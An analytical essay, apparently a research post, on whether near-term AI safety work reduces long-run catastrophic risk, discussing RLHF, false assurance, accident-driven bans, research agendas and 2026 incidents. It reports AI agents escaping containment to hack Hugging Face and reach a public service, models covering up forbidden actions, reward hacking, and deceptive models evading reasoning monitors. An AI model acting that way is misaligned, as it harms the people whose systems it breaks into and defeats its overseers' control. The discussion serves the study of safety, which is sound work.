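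AI companies also link safeguards to wider adoption, but regard this as a benefit. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), writes that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it. He calls strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption".

Some safety work slows its developer down, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company does not plan to bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The chips used for monitoring can't train a stronger model at the same time. Research that made monitoring use less computing power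 would free some of those chips, which is a spillover, but it would also make other companies more willing to monitor their models.

How much near-term safety work increases adoption depends on how much buyers care about safety relative to capability. A hospital or an airline may refuse to buy a product without good evidence that it is reliable, while a programmer may accept an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes because it saves hours of work. Safety work aimed at cautious buyers therefore probably increases adoption more, and those buyers also have the strongest near-term reasons to want it.

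### Methods that also make AI more capable

Learning from human feedback is the best-known safety method that also made AI more useful. Christiano and others developed it from 2017 onwards, partly because more ambitious alignment methods would need it as a component. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make the language model GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with the same approach and set off a rush of investment.

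Critics concluded that people worried about catastrophe had helped to start the race they feared. Christiano responded in 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a review of his own work in which he defended his decision to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought RLHF had so far added little to the commercial value of language models, because training them to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back, he argued, could have made later progress more sudden. People would have underestimated the models' abilities until somebody found a way to bring them out, and would then have had less time to react.

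Christiano was judging his own research, and nobody can know how 2022 would have gone without it. His claim that companies would have developed the method anyway is plausible, since they had good reason to want assistants that follow instructions. But if others would soon have done the same research, the early researchers did little to speed up AI or to make it safer. The argument about sudden progress doesn't have this drawback, but it depends on people using the earlier warning to prepare.

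Current work on reward hacking similarly improves both safety and capabilities. OpenAI says it is making the systems that score its models' work better at detecting cheating. An agent that no longer fakes its test results is both safer and a better programmer. Lehane says OpenAI also wants to build automated researchers that advance alignment and AI capabilities together, which would link the two even more closely. Doubling the speed of both would not obviously make anyone safer, because alignment researchers would have half as long to solve the problem.

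### False assurance

Safety work gives false assurance when people think it has reduced a risk more than it has. Suppose a company will train a new model only if it estimates the chance of disaster is below one in 1,000. Without safeguards the true chance is one in 200, and the company knows this, so it doesn't train the model. New safeguards halve the chance to one in 400, but the company believes they have cut it to one in 2,000 and goes ahead. The world now faces a one in 400 risk of disaster that it would have avoided without the safeguards.

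OpenAI discovered a mistake of this kind in September 2026. Its safety case, the argument that a training run was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. On 20 September an agent got past the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

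The safety case gave too much assurance, but because it set out OpenAI's assumptions, staff could see that the incident had undermined the argument and that the run should stop. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working towards full safety cases. It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

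Monitoring can also create false assurance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors examine, is not always an accurate account of its goals. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that OpenAI knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The monitors deserve more trust if this training works, but the records will look just as reassuring if it doesn't. Research that measures how often monitors miss bad behaviour therefore reduces false assurance, whereas training that only makes a model's reasoning look better would add to it.

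### The Crucial Scenario

Preventing an accident could raise long-run risk if the accident would have led to a ban on developing more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this in *AI Survival Stories* with their Crucial Scenario. In 2030 developers build an AI system that would destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. By 2040 developers have built a more powerful system that can get round the 2030 safety technology, and it destroys humanity.

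The story holds only if the safety technology does not carry over to the later system, losing the city would have led to a lasting ban, and no other warning in the following ten years would have led to one.

*AI Survival Stories* treats the lost chance of a ban on dangerous research as a hidden drawback of safety work, but does not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident spares its victims, and many accidents would do almost nothing to bring about a ban. The paper instead recommends more work on "accident leveraging", or preparing to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban. People who did this would try to hold the whole industry responsible, not just a few reckless companies. They would also have some reason to prefer liability laws to laws requiring a licence before release, since licensing prevents more accidents.

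Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. They think the accident need not kill anyone, and point to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which injured nobody but had a lasting effect on reactor construction in the United States.

An example with numbers shows how large the hidden cost might be. Suppose the long-run risk is 20% without a ban and 10% with one, and preventing a certain accident cuts the chance of a ban from 12% to 10%. If the accident happens, the risk is

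0.12 × 10% + 0.88 × 20% = 18.8%.

If researchers prevent it, the risk is

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 20% = 19%.

Prevention has raised the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The research can make up for this if it also makes AI less dangerous when there is no ban. The chance of no ban is 90%, so to break even the research has to cut the 20% risk in that case by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22 percentage points.

That is a little over 1% of the risk without a ban. Research with the earlier values of g and t would remove only 0.2% of that risk, or 0.04 points, which is far too little. But if preventing the accident cut the chance of a ban only from 10.1% to 10%, the research would need to remove only about 0.011 points, and 0.04 would be more than enough. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the effect on the chance of a ban must vary a great deal between accidents. It also depends on how many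 other accidents happen, because preventing one warning out of twenty probably changes little.

### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general argument, which doesn't mention a ban in its premises. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures are like the chalk under these conditions:

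- A serious safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

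Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that making accidents rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait makes the next accident worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and improvement gets harder as safety approaches perfection. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while causing damage requires no such precision. AI could help with safety, but they argue that the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate. Even if safety measures were usually sufficient, one period when they weren't would be enough for a disaster, which would be worse the later it came.

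They are more sympathetic to measures that also make a fall less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so installing them might be a good idea. Similarly, a system that can quickly halt a misbehaving model limits the damage from a failure that nobody prevented.

One weakness of the analogy is that a climber who falls goes back to the ground, while AI developers keep what they have learned. After a failure they can fix the fault and continue with the same models, so a later failure may involve more powerful AI whether or not they prevented an earlier one. In that case, withholding safety measures would add an early disaster without making the later one smaller.

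Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a version of this objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is plainly the right thing to do. They reply that real cases are less certain, and that the destruction of the village might lead people to protect the town better. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the argument, like the Crucial Scenario, depends on whether accidents really make people stop or become much more careful.

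### Objections to relying on accidents

In the example with the ban, someone who counted only expected deaths could conclude that it was right to let an accident kill a million people to keep the chance of a ban at 12% instead of 10%. With eight billion people alive, 0.2 percentage points of risk amounts to 16 million expected deaths. But the million deaths would be certain, while the two percentage points are a guess. Governments and companies would also have good reason to keep anyone who reasoned this way far from their safeguards.

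Vredenburgh's objection that such a policy uses the victims merely as a means doesn't depend on the numbers. She considers a regulator who keeps the rules loose to promote economic growth, without intending an accident. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as an unintended side effect can be permissible when causing it on purpose is not, so this regulator might escape the objection. But Vredenburgh points out that the plan would then depend on luck, because the accident would have to be severe enough to produce a ban but not to threaten humanity's survival.

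Accidents are also less useful as warnings of accumulative risk. As with the banks in Vredenburgh's comparison, each AI failure could seem manageable while society weakened, so none would lead to stricter regulation. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. For example, a government that blames a rival's AI for an attack may decide to build stronger AI of its own.

Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by preventing the harm and publicising the attempt. In the Crucial Scenario, the technology that saves the city could also record what the system tried to do. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that a near-accident might be enough to cause a ban. Lehane supports laws requiring companies to tell affected organisations promptly when a model breaks through their security and gains access to protected systems. Such rules would warn people without anyone having to let an accident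 happen, but a near-accident may alarm people less than a disaster would.

### What the breach of July 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The breach is a test case for how much effect a warning can have. AI had clearly caused it, and it alarmed people throughout the industry even though nobody died.

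OpenAI quickly stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored these uses as it secured them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. When it announced these steps on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Staff now had to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

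Around the same time, The Next Web reported that Anthropic was saying it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That transfer clearly took effort away from products for safety work, but it began before the breach, so it wasn't a response to it.

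The political reaction was large but produced no ban. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support. A later policy paper, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cites the breach as a reason for governments to require stronger security from AI developers.

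The breach only partly explains these changes. OpenAI's other stated reason for slowing down was early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Lehane also attributes the change of mind about the bills to a recent jump in what models could do. A company may become more cautious because it fears what its next model could do, even if its last one has done no harm.

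The pauses didn't last. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. At about the same time, chief executive Sam Altman told staff he was considering a joint pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The second pause, after the incident of 20 September, ended on 1 October. Customers evidently didn't require a spotless safety record, so near-term safety work may matter less to adoption than the spillover argument suggests, at least for this kind of product.

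Some of the security measures lasted longer. On 23 October, Campbell reported that OpenAI would no longer give its most advanced models internet access during training (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's strongest models continually test its containment, and that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

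This pattern fits a difficulty that Cappelen and colleagues foresaw, which is that after an accident people are tempted to think they can remove the feature that caused it and carry on. OpenAI treated the breach largely as a fault to repair and resumed work as repairs were finished. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards organisation, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

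Near-term safety work therefore helped to end the pauses by giving OpenAI a way to restart with better protection. Someone who hoped the breach would lead to a long halt could see this as a drawback. But the halt probably would not have continued even if no remedy had existed. Rivals were still training models and customers were waiting, so OpenAI might have restarted with weaker safeguards.

One breach without casualties doesn't show how governments would respond to thousands of deaths. For an incident of this size, however, a two-percentage-point change in the chance of a lasting ban now looks like a high estimate. The breach led to weeks of delay and better containment without any of the deaths that a strategy of waiting for accidents would allow.

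### A model that failed its safety tests

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model was less likely than before to give up on a task, and the company had to weigh this gain against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. Here, making a model more capable had made it harder to keep safe, whereas learning from human feedback had made chatbots both more useful and better behaved.

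OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. So safety standards did delay a product, though customers had a successor within weeks of the planned release date. Delays can also be good publicity. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety.

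Delaying a model's release reduces long-run risk less than it may seem to, because the company can keep the model and continue training others. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without having been publicly released. An unreleased model may also write code for its successor.

The episode is also relevant to Christiano's disagreement with Critch about whether companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. OpenAI held back a more persistent model because its behaviour fell short of a standard, which is closer to Critch's view than to the view that companies trade reliability against other qualities. If companies decide this way, better alignment methods lead to earlier releases because models meet the standard sooner. But Critch and Christiano both treated the standard as constant, and OpenAI made its own stricter during 2026. A company can only require models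 to pass tests that somebody has developed, so research on finding bad behaviour can delay releases even while research on correcting it speeds them up.

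## How research agendas combine the two reasons

Researchers are more likely to take a project from a research agenda, a document that lists problems and gives reasons to work on them, than to choose one by asking whether a method will transfer or what side effects it might have. Four well-known agendas from 2015 to 2026 recommend some of the same near-term work but give very different reasons for it.

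### The agendas and their stated reasons

The earliest of the four agendas, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), came out of a 2015 conference. It kept the two reasons apart by listing short-term and long-term priorities separately. An open letter based on the list collected more than 8,000 signatures.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and the law among its short-term priorities. In its example of a legal problem, car makers might face 20,000 lawsuits even if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. The paper also calls for research on making systems behave as intended, which it divides into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification,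 and validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't behave in unwanted ways. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Security means keeping out intruders, and control means being able to correct a system once it is running.

The long-term part uses the same four headings for harder problems. Verification becomes much harder if a system can rewrite itself many times, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of similar systems. Validity now includes getting machines to learn human values, since nobody can write out a complete list of them. Under security, Russell and colleagues suggest "containers" for AI that might misbehave. Under control, they want "corrigible" systems, which don't try to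 stop people from shutting them down or giving them a different purpose.

They justified this extra research separately, by the chance that AI would outperform people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. They argued that the chance need not be high, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. As an example of an expert misjudging a future technology, they noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

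The insurance comparison is a good reply to someone who ignores the risk because it is unlikely. But a research project has no guaranteed benefit, whereas an insurance policy specifies what the company will pay after a fire. In the formula c × (r × g × t − s), the comparison is about r, the probability of the catastrophe, and gives no reason to think that g and t are large enough for the research to help.

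A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, left the long-run case almost entirely out of their argument. They thought people could discuss AI accidents productively without mentioning superintelligence, and that bringing it in could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

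- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it covers up a mess, or disables its own vision, because it gets a reward for seeing no mess.
- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, although it can't keep asking people what they have lost.
- Safe exploration: it should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
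- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to become more important as AI systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings. Readers who feared extinction could see why the problems might matter later, but even those who found that fear absurd could use the list.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which shares two of its four authors with *Concrete Problems*, Hendrycks and colleagues defined machine-learning safety as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event with very large effects. Most of their examples, however, came from the present or recent past. They noted that stop signs can appear on LED panels, on the sides of buses or upside down in a traffic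 officer's hand. They also noted that Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and that two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They wanted research to start early because some mistakes take years to find. Mathematicians, for example, accepted a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for years.

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author explained this choice of reasons in a post for their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post covers many of the same problems but argues from existential risk. In 2021 the case for honest AI was that language models give fluent but invented explanations, so the people monitoring them can't tell when to trust them. In the post, the main worry is that a deceptive AI could hide its plans until nobody could stop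 it.

By December 2026, the behaviour of existing AI systems had become a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to change its agenda. The team had long tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why.

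Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are also becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. It already has tools that translate some of this activity into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

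Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues wrote that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems "on the critical path to AGI going well". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The DeepMind team gave a long-run reason for turning to practical problems, while Lindsey relied mainly on what current models were doing.

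### What counts as AI safety

People who defend their work as "AI safety" may mean quite different things by it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field:

- The Safety Conception: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception: AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems could cause.
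- The Engineering Conception: AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and research belongs to it if it uses that discipline's methods.

They find the Safety Conception in *Concrete Problems* and cite the definition in *Unsolved Problems* as an example of the Catastrophic one. They ask which conception would be best to have, rather than how people use the words now. They judge each conception by how well it explains what the field's central projects have in common and whether it would help reduce harm.

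On explanation, they argue that both narrower conceptions leave out work that plainly belongs. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe, so a conception limited to catastrophic risk would exclude it. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. The Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

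In their argument about reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering projects. They think the first community would do best, because the other two rule out some useful projects before anyone has assessed them. They recommend that AI companies stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider projects whose applicants don't mention existential risk.

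They also reply to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention in such a community. Research on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they suspect it wouldn't.

This leaves the ranking unsettled. Suppose one project would certainly prevent 100 deaths from wrong diagnoses, and another might lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save an expected 800 lives. A funder who trusts the estimate will choose the second project, and one who thinks somebody made it up will choose the first. Both are trying to reduce harm, and both can accept the Safety Conception. They can also easily agree that a community does better if it ranks projects by merit, but its members would still have to work out which projects have merit.

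Harding and Kirk-Giannini's most useful point for the long-run case is that someone who accepts the Catastrophic Conception can count an experiment on a present model as safety research only by also assuming that its lessons will apply to future models. They think that if two papers report similar experiments and only one mentions future systems, it would be wrong to count that paper as safety research and exclude the other.

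That is a fair rule for deciding who belongs to a field, but a funder who is paying to prevent a future catastrophe also needs the results to transfer to future systems. A sentence about those systems in a paper's introduction is not evidence that they will. A researcher who took transfer seriously would usually design the experiment differently, for instance by including models of several sizes.

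Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded. They start from safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. In AI, they argue, the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They call this "concept creep", a term borrowed from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the way ideas about harm expand. For example, psychologists once used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones, and later applied it to adults at work and people online. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion of "safety" is good or bad overall.

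The terms "safety" and "alignment" have also swapped meanings. Around 2015, researchers worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" and broadened it to cover problems such as self-driving cars crashing, which made their subject more respectable. By 2021 many of them preferred "alignment" for the part concerned with extinction, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* had offered "existential safety" as another term for that part. Now people often use "safety" as shorthand for the fear of extinction, and someone who trains chatbots may say they work on alignment to distance themselves from that fear. Five years earlier, the same person might have said they worked on safety for the same reason. Some organisations have switched to "AI security", partly because opponents in American politics associate "safety" with left-wing views.

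These changes make it hard to know what a count of "AI safety" research includes. Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to 1 November 2023. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that about two-thirds of these papers proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk, and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The number of papers published each year had grown steadily since 2016. She concludes that policymakers should treat AI safety as the latest field of engineering safety, alongside aviation and medicine.

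The review is good evidence that most published safety research can be justified without mentioning extinction. It is weaker evidence about why researchers did the work because, as Hendrycks's post shows, people may leave out their concern about extinction when they write for academics. A sample of peer-reviewed papers also excludes blog posts and company reports, which contain much of the discussion of extinction.

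Kasirzadeh uses aviation to answer the objection that present remedies won't work on superintelligence. Early aircraft inspections developed over decades into strict airworthiness rules. The comparison fits most AI risks but not extinction, because aviation regulators improved the rules by learning from crashes, and nobody would be left to learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. She also suggests that visible short-term benefits could help maintain support for long-term research, which could be true even if none of the short-term methods worked on superintelligence.

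### A test for conflation

Two reasons for the same work can both be good if each has its own support. People conflate them when they use evidence for one as evidence for the other. For example, if a filter catches 99% of the chest X-rays that are mistakenly fed into an eye clinic's software, the clinic has a good reason to buy it. A charity that reported the same figure to a donor as progress against rogue AI would be conflating the two reasons.

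Two questions help detect this: whether the agenda would change if its writers gave up either reason, and what result would show that the work had failed in its long-run aim even if it still helped people today.

An agenda might stay the same without the long-run reason, either because both reasons recommend the same projects or because the long-run reason never influenced the choice. To rule out the second explanation, researchers who are building an X-ray filter as a step towards detecting hostile AI should be able to name a result that would disappoint them but still satisfy the clinic. If they can't, they are building a medical filter. One such result would be that the filter misses images someone has altered to look normal, so they should test it on such images.

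The table below applies the test to the four agendas. The failures in the last column are illustrations, not predictions.

| Agenda | If its writers gave up the long-run case | If they gave up the near-term rationale | A result that would show long-run failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | They would drop the research on self-modifying systems and on accepting shutdown | They would drop most of the research on jobs, liability and driverless cars | A system passes verification, rewrites itself and then resists shutdown |
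| Amodei and colleagues | Their stated argument would hardly change | They would need a new argument for much the same problems | A method prevents small accidents but permits very large ones |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | They would put less weight on the rarest and most extreme events | Road signs would remain useful as tests but not as goals | A lie detector stops working on models that know about it |
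| Lindsey | Most of the work would continue, because present models misbehave | Most of it might continue if dangerous systems were only a few years away | Monitors catch careless models but miss those that hide their aims |

Russell and colleagues handle the two reasons best because they say which projects depend on which reason. Even when a topic appears in both parts of their list, they sometimes explain what the long-run version would add. For example, they think theoretical research on verification could be particularly useful if researchers do it with very capable systems in mind.

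*Concrete Problems* makes an argument that barely depends on the long-run case, but it doesn't conflate the two reasons, because it doesn't present office accidents as evidence about extinction. A funder could still conflate them by citing the paper's list of problems as a plan for preventing a takeover. That funder would have to show that the solutions work when the stakes are much higher, and one of the paper's examples shows how they might not.

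To prevent side effects, developers could train a robot to avoid situations in which it has a lot of influence. One measure of influence is called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that a system's possible actions A can carry about the resulting state of the world S:

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where I is mutual information, in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the system could choose its actions. A robot that can reliably put itself in any of eight places has log₂ 8, or 3, bits of empowerment. A machine that can only press or not press one button has at most log₂ 2, or 1, bit, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes. A penalty on empowerment would therefore treat the robot as more dangerous than the machine with the button.

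"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses penalizing a robot for how much potential influence it has over its environment, but explains why this wouldn't quite work as stated. The proposed measure would give little weight to a button that cuts power to a million homes, because the robot can only press it or not. The robot might also break a vase to get rid of its power to break it later. An office trial could reveal the vase problem but might never reveal the button problem. Someone with only the near-term rationale could therefore reasonably accept a method that worked well in offices, whereas someone with the long-run case in mind would have to reject it or find a better measure.

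Arguing openly from existential risk changed some of the recommendations in Hendrycks's post. The post favours teaching models about lasting moral considerations, such as wellbeing and impartiality, over teaching them which films or summaries people like. Those preferences might mean little after extreme changes in the world, and learning them tends to make AI more capable because people also prefer smarter models. The post also recommends "power-averseness", or training models not to gain more power than they need. It concedes that this could make a model less valuable commercially and that armies wouldn't want it. A company with only near-term reasons for safety work would therefore have little reason to train models this way.

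The near-term reasons in the academic version were real, so it was not dishonest, but it gave readers no way to judge the long-run reasons. Reviewers could check its claims about stop signs and calibration. If a funder then took academic approval of the paper as a sign that the research would reduce the risk of extinction, the funder would be relying on a judgment that no reviewer had made.

Hendrycks and his co-author include criticisms of each research area in the post, and some of these suggest how the research could fail. For example, much of the research on honesty relies on goading models into lying in artificial situations, and later models might find ways around the detectors. A detector could therefore be very good at catching staged lies but miss the lies that matter.

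Some research agendas give several motivations for each area, on the grounds that together they make a good case even if no single one is decisive. How strong that case is depends on how independent the motivations are. If five motivations are independent and each has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 41% chance that at least one is. If all five depend on the method working on much more capable systems, and there is only a 10% chance of that, the chance that any of them is right is at most 10%.

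Anthropic's change of priorities is the hardest case. A company whose models have broken into other people's computers needs to know why, whether or not it fears human extinction. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years also has a long-run reason to prefer tools that will be ready by then, though the models will have changed a great deal after 18 months.

The near-term and long-run reasons would lead the team to judge a monitor by different standards. To be useful now, it has to catch models that act recklessly and make no effort to hide it. For the long-run aim, it also has to catch a model that has learned to hide its intentions, and it has to keep working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic could measure both with each new model. If the monitor's success rate stayed high on reckless models but fell on models that researchers had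 secretly trained to pursue a bad goal, the team would know that the monitor was a good product safeguard but a poor defence against takeover.

The new priorities also have a drawback for the long-run aim. A complete explanation of a neural network, if anyone could produce one, might show that it contained no hidden goal. A monitor that translates part of a model's activity into text can find some hidden goals but can't show that there are no others. Someone who expected dangerous systems to be thirty years away might therefore have kept the old agenda. Lindsey's choice makes more sense if dangerous systems are close, or if no one could produce a complete explanation anyway.

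### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of the long-run case often make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and divide it into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so they examine the evidence for each.

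Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. AI executives do have a lot of influence over policy, but tobacco and energy companies used similar influence to play down risks. Google took an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, which suggests that present harms still worry companies. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased.

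They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept there may be some trade-offs. This seems right about the claim that talk of extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda. It is less convincing against the weaker claim that present harms would have received even more attention without such talk, because attention that held steady might otherwise have risen. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so it is worth looking for evidence from other people.

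For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans beforehand so that they couldn't choose their hypotheses to fit the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

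This is better evidence than anecdotes about governors and companies, because the researchers controlled which headlines people saw. However, it applies to public concern, and survey respondents can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, while a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject.

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered separately whether the two causes competed for media attention, money and talent. She thought they did compete for media attention, and would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence altogether, since most of their articles were alarmist and put researchers off. She saw little competition for money, because donors worried about advanced AI would mostly not have funded anything else, and little for talent, because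 the field was tiny and attracted different people. She added that interpretability and defences against adversarial attacks were useful for both causes.

Her point about talent is less certain now that the field is much larger. The same interpretability researchers have to split their time between developing a complete theory of neural networks and finding the causes of recent incidents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given the complete theory lower priority.

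Some critics go further and argue that work on familiar human failings makes research on superintelligence largely unnecessary. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or badly organised, so correcting these faults, which society already has reasons to do, would also prevent the catastrophe. This reverses the inference from long-run fear to near-term work, and it has a similar gap. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. For example, a company could become much better at avoiding biased hiring software without learning anything about when to stop training a dangerous model.

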